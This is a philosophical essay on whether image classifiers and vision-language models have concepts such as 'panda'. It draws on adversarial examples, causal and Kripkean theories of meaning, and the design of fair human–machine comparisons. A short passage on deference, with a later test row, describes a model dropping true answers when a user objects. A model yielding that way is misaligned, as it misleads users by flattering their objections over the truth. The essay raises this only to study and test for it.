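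Adversarial examples are the main evidence on the other side. Freiesleben takes the panda misclassified as a gibbon to show that a network can fail to learn which features should carry more weight than others. Even if the network detects something very gibbon-like in the altered panda's texture, it should give more weight to the animal's shape. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that far more of the useful ones are non-human.

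Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, suggest a reason to expect this. People share concepts partly because they need to talk to each other about the world, and they face many different tasks. An image classifier has only one task, shortcuts are often enough for it, and nobody trains the classifier to communicate.

These arguments are stronger for the features that a network uses than for the concept "panda". Two birdwatchers can share the concept of a nightingale even if one identifies the bird by its song and the other by its plumage. A network that recognised pandas by a texture people ignore could likewise share our concept, as long as it used the texture only as a way of finding pandas. But the classifier follows the texture even when everything else in the picture indicates a panda, which is evidence against its sharing our concept. A birdwatcher who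 found that a nightingale's song was coming from a loudspeaker would stop believing that a bird was making it.

Freiesleben is even more sceptical of claims that single units stand for human concepts, including the aeroplane units that Räz mentions. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if the region it responded to overlapped with the region people had marked by as little as 4 per cent. Even their best examples overlapped by only about 30 per cent. In one network, as many as 37 units counted as aeroplane detectors. When the researchers removed units, accuracy on the affected label fell by about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Such units respond to aeroplanes but contribute little to recognising them, so they do badly on Freiesleben's second condition. The concept could still be spread over many units.

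### Models that can also reason about pandas

A vision-language model can do most of what the classifier could not. Given the sentence "There is a panda in the garden", it can generate the conclusions that the animal is a mammal, that it will want bamboo and that someone should call the zoo. It can also describe a hungry panda and a sleeping keeper, then a sleeping panda and a hungry keeper, without a picture. This is close to sufficient for having the concept on the inferential account, which requires only a disposition to draw the right inferences. The model also meets any reasonable version of the generality constraint, at least if producing and using the right sentences counts as entertaining the thoughts. But for Evans, entertaining a thought required knowing what it would be for the thought to be true, and fluent sentences are weaker evidence of that.

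Deference is harder to judge. Such a model has learned the word "panda" from a large amount of human writing, and within a conversation it can accept a correction, as Burge's patient did. But the patient deferred to a doctor because doctors know about arthritis. If a model gives up a true belief as readily as a false one when a user objects, it is deferring to the user regardless of what the user knows. To count as relying on a community in Burge's sense, it would have to give more weight to people who are likely to know.

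These models still mislabel perturbed pictures, as Zhao and colleagues showed by attacking commercial models. On the bare sorting account, this error has the same bearing on whether they have the concept as it did for the classifier. On the other accounts, it looks more like the agnosia patient's mistake. A model that calls the altered panda a gibbon may still know what a panda is, and we can find out by asking it. If it then says that the animal in the picture is an ape that swings through the trees, it is reasoning correctly from a wrong identification, like a person who backs away from a cat after mistaking it for a skunk.

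A less flattering possibility is that the model might combine something like the blind zoologist's knowledge, acquired from text, with a separate, unreliable image classifier whose labels it accepts without checking. It would then have the concept on most accounts, but its visual recognition would contribute little to its having it. In a person, knowledge and visual recognition usually work together. Someone who knows that pandas have black eye patches and round ears can use that knowledge to correct a first impression, which o3 failed to do even when it detected something suspicious.

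Lovering and Pavlick's experiments bear on this only indirectly. All five of their networks failed the causal test, including two image encoders from CLIP, which many vision-language models use to process pictures. But in those experiments a simple readout produced the names. A language model attached to the same encoder might use the ingredients that the readout did not use.

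## When a wrong label is a mistake about pandas

An answer can be mistaken only if it means something. GoogLeNet produces a list of 1,000 numbers, and a separate file matches each position in the list to an English word. If someone shuffled the words in that file, the network would compute exactly what it did before but mislabel nearly everything. So the label "gibbon" gets its meaning from how people use it, and by that standard "gibbon" is a false answer for the altered image of a panda.

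A clock that runs an hour slow is wrong in the same way, but it has no mistaken belief about the time. We can say that the network has the concept "panda" and misapplied it only if its internal states stand for pandas and gibbons, whatever words the file contains. Let G be the state that makes "gibbon" the top answer. It is hard to say what makes G about gibbons.

### The disjunction problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of theories that start from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. Smoke means fire in much the same way. But if smoke means fire, there must really be a fire, whereas a thought can be false. In 1984 Jerry Fodor gave the resulting difficulty its best-known name, the disjunction problem. Suppose a fox in poor light triggers the mental state that dogs usually trigger. We want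 to say that the person mistook a fox for a dog. But foxes cause the state too, so a causal theory has to explain why the state doesn't mean "dog or fox". If it did mean that, the person would have made no mistake.

For the classifier, the argument runs:

1. G means whatever causes it.
2. Gibbons cause it, and so do pandas perturbed towards "gibbon".
3. Therefore G means "gibbon or perturbed panda".
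4. The altered picture shows a perturbed panda.
5. Therefore the answer was correct.

The same steps would turn every error into a success, so a causal theory has to restrict step 1 to some of the causes. It also has to specify which point in the chain of causes G is about. A camera, a file and a pattern of pixels come between a gibbon and G, and G could be about the pattern. This reading is hard to dismiss for a system that has received only pixels, especially because the perturbation probably adds some of the patterns found in real photographs of gibbons. If G means "gibbon-pattern", the answer was again correct.

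### Training, function and dependence

Fred Dretske's solution is that the learning period fixes what a learner's internal state means. A teacher trains the learner until the state responds to dogs and not to foxes or stuffed toys. If a fox triggers the state after training, the state misrepresents the fox as a dog. Fodor objected that nobody can say when learning ends. That is a legitimate worry about people, but engineers stop training a classifier at a definite moment and freeze its weights.

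Fodor's other objection is harder to answer. If the student had met a fox just before her training ended, it would have triggered the state then too, so perhaps she had learned "dog or fox". An attacker could likewise have fooled GoogLeNet an hour before its training ended. A defender can reply that the training program would have compared the answer with the label "panda" and adjusted the weights against "gibbon". But the picture would have had that label only because a person had judged that it showed a panda. Causal theories are supposed to explain meaning without relying on anyone's judgements or intentions, so for Fodor this reply is circular.

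The labels also don't settle whether GoogLeNet's G means "gibbon" or "gibbon-pattern". The photographs labelled "gibbon" show gibbons, but they also tend to contain the fragile patterns that go with gibbons, and training rewards a response to either. The same question arises for the network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on perturbed photographs of dogs labelled "cat". If its "cat" state means "perturbed dog", the network is wrong about every real cat that it labels "cat". If the state means "cat-pattern", then G may well mean "gibbon-pattern".

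Another solution appeals to function. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, so the same column could serve as a pressure gauge. It measures temperature because it was built to do so. Engineers built GoogLeNet to name objects, so G has the function of reporting gibbons, and it performed that function badly on the altered panda. This is the easiest way to count the wrong label as a mistake, but a mistake in this sense doesn't require a concept. A thermometer that misreads because the pressure has changed has also failed at its function, and nobody credits it with the concept "temperature".

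A biological function does not depend on a designer. Suppose some rabbits have neurons that fire when dogs are near and make them freeze, and these rabbits survive and breed. The neurons then have the function of registering dogs. Fodor replied that neurons that registered anything resembling a dog would have saved the rabbits just as well. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander answered that only real dogs eat rabbits, so avoiding real dogs explains the rabbits' survival. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Agar countered that the best explanation might then refer only to a predator with certain characteristics, not to dogs.

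Training is a little like natural selection, because it keeps the weights that work, but nothing in it corresponds to the dog eating the rabbit. It kept these weights because they lowered a penalty, which fell whenever the network's answer matched the label on file. We can explain why it kept them equally well by going back to gibbons, since people labeled the photographs by the animals in them, or by stopping one step short, at the patterns in the photographs.

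Fodor's own solution, *asymmetric dependence*, looks instead at which causes depend on which. G means "gibbon" if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that gibbons cause G.
2. Anything else that causes G does so only because gibbons do, whereas gibbons would still cause G without it.
3. This dependence holds at each moment, whatever the order in which the links arose.

The third condition deals with cases such as Pavlov's dog, which salivates at a bell only because it first salivated at food.

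Robust classifiers offer some support for half of the second condition, since adversarial training weakens the link between perturbed pandas and "gibbon" but largely preserves the link between gibbons and "gibbon". The other half is doubtful because an attacker's program uses the weights to calculate which changes to the input will raise G, and it could do the same for an output that no animal triggers. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised a similar objection about people, with a microelectrode in the role of the perturbation. The microelectrode could produce the brain state for "dog" whether or not dogs could.

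Pixel patterns make this problem worse. Suppose a single pattern connects gibbons to G. If gibbons changed their appearance, they would stop causing G, but the pattern would still cause it. If the pattern stopped causing G, gibbons would stop too. The link from gibbons therefore depends on the link from the pattern and not the other way round. By Fodor's conditions, G then means the pattern. If there are many such patterns, no single link supports all the others, and G may mean nothing at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for human perception, but calls the single pattern an unrealistic assumption there. The assumption is more realistic for a classifier, which has only pictures, than for a person, who can also hear a gibbon or read about one.

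### Kripke on dispositions and competence

Saul Kripke argued in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein that an appeal to competence cannot settle what anybody means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out his example. Someone who has never added numbers larger than 57 answers "125" when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant *quaddition*, which gives the same result as addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so she should have said "5". Every sum she has done is consistent with both addition and quaddition.

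She might point to her dispositions, meaning what she would answer if asked. But people also have dispositions to make mistakes. Someone who never carries a digit will answer "28" to 19 + 19. If dispositions fix meaning, she means a function without carrying, and 28 is correct. It is tempting to reply that her competence is in addition and that failing to carry is a performance error. Kripke's argument against this reply is:

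1. To separate competence from performance error, one must sort her dispositions into those that express what she means and those that come from interference.
2. Failing to carry is interference only if she means addition. If she means the function without carrying, it is her competence at work.
3. Therefore the sorting presupposes the meaning that it was supposed to establish.

Kripke made the same point about machines when he argued that a calculator malfunctions only relative to what it is supposed to compute. An observer who takes G to mean "gibbon or perturbed panda" would say that GoogLeNet labeled the altered picture correctly and that a robust classifier that answered "panda" was wrong.

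Part of Kripke's case does not apply to classifiers. He stressed that people's dispositions don't cover every case of addition, because some numbers are too large for anyone to think about. There are finitely many 8-bit pictures of the size GoogLeNet accepts ($256^{150{,}528}$), and the network's weights determine an answer to every one of them. But a complete table of those answers would not show which ones were errors, even though it would contain every answer the network is disposed to give. Kripke argues that the same problem arises for people, because meaning concerns how someone should answer and dispositions determine only how they will.

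One of several replies comes from Jared Warren, who argues that the meaning is what a person stably answers in the overwhelming majority of *normal* situations, such as when she is not drunk or exhausted. For a classifier, one could define normal pictures, without mentioning gibbons, as those that nobody has chosen by searching for what changes the classifier's output. This definition excludes the altered panda but not the ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong. Even if only gibbons trigger G in normal pictures, Fodor would ask why G must mean the same thing in abnormal ones.

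A different reply is that the disposition to follow the rule is there but something masks it, as packing foam masks the fragility of a glass. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reject this because some of the interfering dispositions are fairly permanent and belong to the agent. The same is true of GoogLeNet, because although the attacker's pattern comes from outside, like the foam, the sensitivity to it lies in the same fixed weights that the network uses to recognise pandas.

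David Lewis thought that some meanings are better candidates than others because they pick out more natural properties. Quaddition, he wrote, is "worse by a disjunction" than addition. By this test, "gibbon" is clearly a better candidate than "gibbon or perturbed panda", and I know of no neater answer to the original disjunction problem. The test is less effective at ruling out "gibbon-pattern", which may be a single property of pictures and need not contain an "or". One standard objection to Lewis is that people know what they mean without working out which properties are natural, but this does not matter here because no one claims that GoogLeNet knows what G means.

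Kripke's solution, which he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, does without a fact that fixes the meaning. On this solution, we say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough, especially in simple cases, and if his wrong answers are not often bizarre. A classifier agrees with people on nearly all ordinary photographs, but "gibbon" for an obvious panda is like "5" for 68 + 57. The verdict on the classifier then depends on how common attacks are, as it does on the account that requires only a state that tracks pandas.

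Noam Chomsky, whose notion of competence was one of Kripke's targets, replied that attributing a rule to a speaker is an ordinary scientific hypothesis about an inner state. Scholz argues in *'Kriptenstein's' Skeptical Paradox and Chomsky's Reply* that this reply is inadequate and that its failure reveals an incoherence in the foundations of generative linguistics. Chomsky's approach is at least practical for networks, because researchers can inspect and alter their inner states. They might find that teapot features leaked into G and that removing the leak brings back "panda". That would identify the mechanism behind the network's answer, but it would not by itself show that "panda" was the right answer.

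Non-reductionists, such as Barry Stroud and Claudine Verheggen, deny that anyone can explain meaning in more basic terms. Verheggen holds that to have thoughts, one must be aware that one could be mistaken, and that this awareness comes from talking with another person about a shared world. A classifier doesn't have this awareness, so on this view G was never about gibbons.

Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence largely avoids Kripke's argument, because it measures a system against a standard of success on a task. The experimenter can stipulate that the correct answer for a picture of a panda is "panda". But competence at a task that people have set does not show which concept, if any, the network uses to perform it.

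### Buckner's case that the answer may be correct

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, questions whether the answers that networks give to adversarial images are mistakes at all. For perturbed images, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Networks can learn to classify ordinary photographs from adversarial examples alone, and removing the fragile patterns from their training pictures makes them less accurate.
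2. So these patterns occur in natural pictures and help to predict the right label.
3. People may fail to use them only because human eyes or minds are not sharp enough.
4. It would be mere anthropocentrism to disqualify a useful pattern because people cannot detect it.
5. So an answer based on such a pattern is not necessarily a blunder.

Buckner compares the patterns to those that let AlphaFold predict protein folding better than specialists could. Buckner also gives the example of birds with four types of colour receptor, which see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us.

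The first two premises are well supported for some perturbations, though not for those that Nakkiran built to fool a single network. The fourth is reasonable. But it does not follow that "gibbon" was correct for the altered panda. A planted fingerprint matches the suspect's finger, and fingerprints are good evidence, but a detective who concludes from it that the suspect was in the room is wrong.

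The answer also ignores most of the evidence. Suppose that the fragile pattern appears in 60 per cent of gibbon photographs and 3 per cent of panda photographs, while black eye patches and round ears appear together in 0.01 per cent of gibbon photographs and 95 per cent of panda photographs. If the two kinds of evidence are independent and the animals equally common, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{gibbon})}{P(\text{panda})} = \frac{0.60}{0.03}\times\frac{0.0001}{0.95} \approx \frac{1}{475}$$

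With these invented figures, the pattern is real and favours "gibbon" by 20 to 1, yet "panda" is still by far the better answer.

Buckner also remarks that artificially generated images usually have no ground truth about what they "really" depict. That is fair for a swirl that an evolutionary program generated from scratch. But the panda picture began as a photograph, and in 1977 the philosopher Dennis Stampe proposed a test for what a photograph depicts. A picture is a photograph of Judy rather than her identical twin Trudy if Judy played the right part in producing it. By that test, the altered picture is still a photograph of a panda. The network's answer is correct only if G is about patterns, in which case the answer doesn't identify the animal in the picture.

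### Patterns like lens flare

Buckner's other proposal is that some of these patterns are *artefacts*, which are neither random noise nor features of the thing observed. It has four steps:

1. An instrument can create systematic, repeatable patterns through its interaction with the world. A lens flare, for example, depends on the lens as well as on the light.
2. Such patterns carry information. A flare indicates where a light source is and how bright it is.
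3. They mislead anyone who does not know where they come from, such as a viewer who takes a flare in *Star Trek* for a phaser beam.
4. A deep network transforms a picture many times, so it may produce artefacts too, and its fragile patterns may be among them.

For this reason Buckner would neither trust the patterns nor throw them away until researchers understand their origins.

One of the examples comes from mathematics. A sum of smooth waves can approximate a signal that jumps suddenly from −1 to 1:

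$$\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}$$

Just after the jump, the sum overshoots to about 1.18, whether it has five waves or 125. Adding waves only moves the overshoot closer to the jump. The overshoot is very useful for locating the jump but unreliable for measuring the signal's height. In a heart recording, it might help a doctor pick out the phases of a beat, but it could cause a serious error in setting a pacemaker's voltage. Whether a pattern counts as an artefact therefore depends partly on what one wants to know.

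This fits the panda better than the first proposal does, because it allows a pattern to be informative even when the answer is wrong. Simple clean-up works on some early perturbed images, and the network can then classify the picture as a panda again with the same weights, as one would expect if a removable disturbance had hidden a competence. But tougher attacks survive this treatment, and the analogy with lens flare is imperfect, because a flare comes from a real lamp and the perturbation didn't come from a real gibbon. The perturbation is more like a flare added to a finished film on a computer. A viewer who inferred from that flare that there was a lamp on the set would be mistaken, even if she understood lenses well.

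It is also unclear whether the pattern is an artefact of GoogLeNet in particular. Buckner suggests triangulation, since a pattern that many different methods find is less likely to be an artefact of any of them. Standard perturbations often fool several networks into the same answer, which counts against an artefact. But agreement between networks with similar designs and training photographs is weak evidence, because they could all share the same artefact.

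Buckner also uses Goh's distinction between two kinds of fragile feature. *Ensembles* are groups of weak features that would be reliable if combined, and scientists might want to keep them. *Containments* mix a reliable feature with a useless one. If G responded to a gibbon's long arms mixed with a useless texture, an attacker could raise G through the texture alone. The case for calling "gibbon" a performance error would then be strongest, because the texture that caused the error would have contributed nothing to the network's successes. Nobody has shown that the panda picture worked this way.

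### When "it has the concept and made a mistake" can be true

The statement is true only if G means "gibbon", the corresponding state for pandas means "panda", and having such a state, or sorting by it, is enough for having the concept. The theories differ on whether G means "gibbon".

| What fixes the meaning | What G means | The answer on the altered panda |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that causes G | Gibbon or perturbed panda | Correct |
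| Training history | Gibbon, if the labellers' judgements count; otherwise undecided | A mistake, or undecided |
| The engineers' purpose | Gibbon | A mistake |
| Asymmetric dependence | Gibbon-pattern, or nothing | Correct, or neither right nor wrong |
| Agreement with a community | Gibbon, while bizarre answers are rare | A mistake |

A bare classifier has the concept "panda" only on accounts that require no more than sorting or tracking pandas. Combined with the engineers' purpose, or with the training history and the labellers' judgements, these accounts make it true that a wrong label is a mistake about pandas. But they also imply that a thermostat, which tracks temperature and acts on it, has the concept "temperature" and makes mistakes about it. Anyone who finds that absurd has to require more than tracking, and must then accept that the classifier had no concept to misapply.

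Defenders of the network cannot also call its answer correct. If G means "gibbon-pattern", GoogLeNet was right about the altered picture, but its "panda" state presumably means "panda-pattern". In that case, it lacks the concept "panda" even when it labels an ordinary panda correctly, and the sceptic's conclusion follows without the error as evidence.

A vision-language model can satisfy more of the accounts. If it calls the altered panda a gibbon, reasons accordingly, and accepts correction from a reliable source, then it is mistaken about pandas according to an inferential account of the concept combined with a communal account of the meaning. Kripke's sceptic would still object, but the objection applies equally to a zoologist who mistakes a gibbon for a siamang.

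## What a fair test of concept possession requires

When a vision-language model calls a panda a gibbon, its other answers are the best guide to whether it has made a mistake about pandas or has no concept of a panda. How much those answers reveal depends on the test. Researchers have several times reported a deep difference between people and machines that shrank or vanished when someone changed the test. The reasons this happened suggest rules for testing whether a model has a concept.

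### Pictures chosen for each subject

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, tested how little of a picture people need to recognise an object. They cropped photographs or lowered the resolution, step by step, until more than half of the participants could no longer name the object. Recognition failed suddenly. For example, people can recognise an aeroplane from a patch that shows its cockpit and a wheel, but not from a slightly smaller patch.

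The *recognition gap* measures this drop as the share of people who recognise the smallest recognisable patch minus the share who recognise the largest unrecognisable one. If these shares are 90 and 20 per cent, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer models that saw the same patches. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that are critical for recognition but were missing from the models of the time.

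The patches, however, were at the limit of what people could recognise, and a network's limit may be different. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) therefore let a network select its own patches. They used BagNet-33, which bases its answers on patches of 33 by 33 pixels. Their program cropped or shrank each picture, kept the version in which the network was most confident of the right label, and repeated this until that confidence was below 50 per cent for every smaller version. On Ullman's original photographs, the average gap was now 0.99.

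That figure is not directly comparable with 0.71, because it measures a fall in a single network's confidence, while 0.71 measures a fall in the share of people who succeed. A network that is usually either very sure or not sure at all will show a steep drop almost anywhere. The figure of 0.14 also came from other models. So the experiment refutes the claim that machines have no sudden drop, but it does not show that the two drops have the same cause. People and networks also need different patches, so they differ in what they rely on, though Firestone considers this a less fundamental difference. In the reverse comparison, from a study that Funke and colleagues cite, people had only a small gap on patches selected for a network, yet nobody would conclude from this that people lack something critical for recognition.

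A fair test should choose the pictures for each subject by the same procedure, even if the pictures then differ. Firestone compares this with research on how animals learn from rewards, where rats get water, children get stickers and adults get money. Giving rats money too would make the rewards identical, but the comparison would be worthless because money doesn't motivate rats.

Perturbed pictures are usually as one-sided as Ullman's patches. An attacker searches for pictures on which the network fails, and researchers then show those pictures to people. The nearest equivalent for people would be pictures perturbed using robust classifiers. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, these perturbations changed most people's answers.

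### Instructions that only people received

The nested sentences that trouble human readers also led to an unfair comparison. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) reports how well transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, match verbs to nouns. One example of the hardest type of sentence is "The pandas that the keeper near the cages feeds are hungry". The verb "feeds" must agree with "keeper", a singular noun between two plural ones. The best transformer was close to perfect on shorter nested sentences, but all the models did worse than chance on this pattern.

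Only the human participants in this line of research had received any preparation, so Lampinen gave the models examples. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), he put two or eight example sentences before each test sentence. With two examples, a small model did at least as well as people, and better on some of the more complex sentences. A large model did better than people on almost every type of sentence. Eight examples improved both models significantly.

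The examples are much more likely to have removed an obstacle than to have taught the models the grammar they were supposed to know already. As with retraining, we can check this by considering what the examples would do for a system that lacked the competence. Two sentences can indicate that the task concerns agreement between nouns and verbs, but they could not teach English grammar to a network with random weights. They also contained less information than the instructions people had received.

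Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar obstacle in research on animals. An animal that sees a mark on its face in a mirror and leaves it alone may not recognise itself, or it may not care about the mark. Similarly, a sentence given without instructions gives a language model no sign that grammar matters. A test of the concept of a panda should therefore give the person and the model the same explanation and practice pictures.

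### Real people as the standard

Buckner uses the word *anthropofabulation* for scoring non-human performance against an inflated picture of human ability. Buckner disputes, for example, the complaint that neural networks need too much data. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee cannot have played more than 50,000. Critics contrast such figures with people's ability to learn a new handwritten character from one example. Buckner replies that human learning involves more examples than people commonly suppose. Someone who learns a new character at a glance has already been looking at handwriting for years.

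Firestone adds that people who laugh at a machine's errors tend to imagine a skilled person in good conditions. He mentions Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well their behaviour and internal activity match those of humans and other primates. A small child would almost certainly get a low score for behaviour, despite having a human brain.

A fair comparison requires testing people properly. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022), Cowley, Natter and colleagues found that some well-known claims of superhuman performance rest on very little human data. One comparison on image classification used a single person as its human baseline, which could as easily be too low as too high.

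Cowley and colleagues propose three principles. Researchers should first list the abilities and weaknesses that people bring to a task besides the ability under study, such as fatigue, limited memory, reading and experience of the world. They should then give people and machines the same trials, or at least trials of matched difficulty. Finally, they should run the human part of the study as psychologists would, with a pilot, participants from outside the research team, attention checks, a random order of trials and a report of how much people differ from one another.

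An inflated standard does not explain the network's error on the altered panda image. The people whom Veerabadran and colleagues tested named perturbed objects with few errors, so the standard is high in this case because ordinary people perform that well.

### A nearly perfect score without the concept

Fairness also requires suspicion of success. The checklist by Funke and colleagues has five points:

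1. Isolate the property under study from the many other differences between the systems.
2. Align the experimental conditions.
3. Separate what is sufficient for a task from what is necessary.
4. Test whether a finding generalises to other tasks and pictures.
5. Resist the habit of interpreting other systems in human terms.

One of their experiments shows why the last three matter for concepts. Participants had to decide whether a picture contained a closed outline among stray lines. People were right 88 per cent of the time and a ResNet-50 trained on such pictures 99.95 per cent, which might suggest that the network had learned what "closed" means.

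Funke and colleagues then tried 15 variations without training the network further. The network handled curved outlines and outlines with more corners than any it had trained on. But when the lines were thicker or had a different colour, it did little better than chance. People scored 91 per cent when the lines were white instead of black.

BagNet-33 processes only small patches of a picture, so it cannot follow an outline around it, yet it scored nearly 90 per cent on the same task. The stray lines in the training pictures were all fairly long, so a short line with a loose end indicated an open outline. ResNet-50 probably did not depend much on this clue, since it succeeded on pictures with short stray lines, where BagNet-33 failed. Nobody had intended the clue, and people would be unlikely to notice it.

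Funke and colleagues write in a caption that the network "did not learn the concept of closedness", but in the main text they acknowledge that this is hard to prove. Their caution is reasonable, because the unfamiliar colour might interfere with a sound way of detecting closed outlines. Training the network on an unrelated task with white lines, such as counting them, would test this without giving it any information about closure. If the network could then recognise closed white outlines, the colour had been an obstacle. If it still failed, its rule was probably never about closure.

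### How far a confirmed difference reaches

A fair test can also count against the machine. Firestone's example is the same-different task. Kim and colleagues' convolutional networks failed it, in one version even after a million examples. Firestone treats this as a real difference, like the chimpanzee Nim's failure to learn sign language.

The difference held for those networks, but not for convolutional networks in general. Funke and colleagues point out that the networks had at most six layers. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on 28,000 pictures. It reached high accuracy on all 23 problems in the collection, including the same-different ones. Kim and colleagues had suspected that same-different problems require feedback, as in human attention and working memory. ResNet-50 has no feedback connections, so feedback may help but is not necessary.

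When the network had only 1,000 training pictures, it did worse on same-different problems than on problems about position. This does not establish a difference from people, because people come to the experiment after a lifetime of comparing things. A human visual system that had to learn both kinds of problem from scratch might also do worse on same-different problems.

ResNet-50 is an old design, and failures found in 2018 don't show what models can do in 2026. Funke and colleagues warn that ResNet-50's success might not carry over to other collections of problems. A network could also solve these problems by some rule other than sameness, just as BagNet solved the closed-outline task by a rule other than closure. A report of a confirmed difference or success should therefore name the system, its training and the range of pictures.

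### Whether two systems fail on the same pictures

Accuracy tests cannot settle whether a network sees as people do, because two systems can be equally accurate but fail on different pictures. A simple alternative is *mean agreement*, the share of pictures on which both give the same answer. Because people also disagree with each other, a network's score should be compared with the rate at which people agree, known as the human ceiling. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, for example, robust classifiers matched people 67 per cent of the time and the human ceiling was 81 per cent, so the relevant shortfall was 14 points rather than 33.

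Agreement also needs a floor, because two accurate observers will agree on most pictures by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, deal with this by measuring *error consistency*. They record only whether each answer is right or wrong. If the two observers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on this share of the pictures:

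$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency compares the observed share with the expected one:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and 1 means that the observers fail on exactly the same pictures. Suppose that a person is right on 90 per cent of the pictures and a model on 80 per cent, and that on 80 per cent of them both are right or both are wrong. That sounds like close agreement. But the expected share is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so

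$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.23$$

In a set of 100 pictures, this means that the person and the model both fail on five, compared with the two expected by chance. κ cannot reach 1 here because the model makes twice as many errors as the person. Even if the person failed only where the model failed, κ would be about 0.62.

Small samples make κ unreliable. With 100 pictures, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a κ of 0.23 runs from about 0 to 0.46. With 1,000, it runs from about 0.16 to 0.30. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier work reported κ without such intervals. It finds that the general difference between people and machines remains, but that many reported differences between vision models are not statistically significant.

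On pictures such as the cat with elephant skin, κ was 0.331 between pairs of people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system, made errors far more like those of ResNet-50 (κ = 0.711) than those of people (κ = 0.066). People and networks saw the same pictures and chose from the same 16 categories, so the difference between them is harder to attribute to the test than the one Ullman reported.

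More recent models have caught up with people in accuracy without making the same errors. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six distortions that were unlikely to appear in models' training data, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny unrelated pictures or covering it with stickers. They compared 58 models with 19 people. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, though people did better on the most severe version of a distortion that breaks the picture into bent vertical lines. Yet κ between models and people ranged only from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use clues people ignore, including the background.

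κ has blind spots of its own. If a person calls a panda a badger and a model calls it a teapot, both are wrong and the measure counts them as consistent. High consistency does not prove that two systems work alike either, since two computer programs can sort a list by different steps and always produce the same result. Low consistency is better evidence, but it is evidence about whether they see alike. Two students who both know the grammar of a language may slip on different sentences.

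### Evidence beyond the answers

Some sceptics hold that no pattern of answers is enough to show that a system possesses a concept. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* criticises what it calls the *ascription fallacy*, the inference that a system that performs like a person also has the competence that explains the person's performance. Its main example is Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers present it as a candidate for a unified model of cognition. But on one well-known decision task, general-purpose language models given only a description of the task predicted people's choices about as well. So a model can fit human choices well without whatever Centaur gained from its fine-tuning.

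The proposed remedy is the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which scores a system from 0 to 1. By default, half of the score depends on how many mechanisms from a chosen theory of human cognition the system implements. A quarter depends on the breadth of its abilities, and a quarter on how closely it matches human accuracy, errors and response times. A system with none of the theory's mechanisms can therefore score at most about 0.5, however well it performs. A system also loses points for being more accurate than people, because any departure from the human average lowers its score.

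This makes sense for judging whether a model can help to explain the human mind, which is the grid's purpose, but it would be a poor test of concept possession. Millière and Rathkopf adopt the philosopher Ali Boyle's idea that human abilities should guide the search for a competence but not be conditions for having it. If the definition of a competence includes its physical basis in people, no computer can have it, and no experiment is needed to show this. Millière and Rathkopf's complaint about mechanistic chauvinism applies to the grid if someone uses its score to decide whether a system has the concept "panda".

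The sceptics are still right that answers can mislead, as the network that recognised closed outlines only in familiar colours shows. It can be fair to ask for internal evidence from models but not from people, because psychologists interpret people's answers using many assumptions about how people generally work. Millière and Rathkopf note that there is no prior reason to expect these assumptions to hold for language models. Internal evidence can fill that gap. A readout alone is not enough, because the evidence should establish that a state tracking pandas contributes to the model's answers across many situations, whether or not anything similar happens in a brain.

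### A test battery for "panda"

No single task can establish that a system possesses a concept. Millière gives the example of GPT-3, which seemed to match nine-year-olds on a classic test of understanding false beliefs. When another researcher changed details of the stories without changing the inference they required, the model failed. Millière recommends materials that cannot have been in the training data, pairs of items that differ in one respect, several tasks for each capacity, several responses to each item, and control conditions.

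The following battery of tests applies these rules to a person and a vision-language model. The last two columns set out in advance how to interpret the failures.

| Part | Task | Counts for missing competence | Points to a performance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | Describe new photographs of pandas and similar animals | Confuses them far more often than people do, even after follow-up questions | Omits the panda from a description but names it when asked |
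| Unusual pictures | Describe a panda in an office, a dog dyed to look like a panda, and an empty bamboo enclosure | Follows the setting or the colouring and ignores the animal | Fails mainly where people fail too |
| Perturbed pictures | Describe originals, perturbed versions and versions with the pattern upside down | Removing the cause of the errors also damages ordinary recognition | The right answer returns and ordinary answers stay the same |
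| Inferences | Answer questions about pandas without a picture | Draws the same conclusions about a panda and a toy panda | Fails only when a question also requires something else, such as long arithmetic |
| Hints | Reconsider right and wrong answers | Gives up right answers as readily as wrong ones | Corrects wrong answers and keeps right ones |
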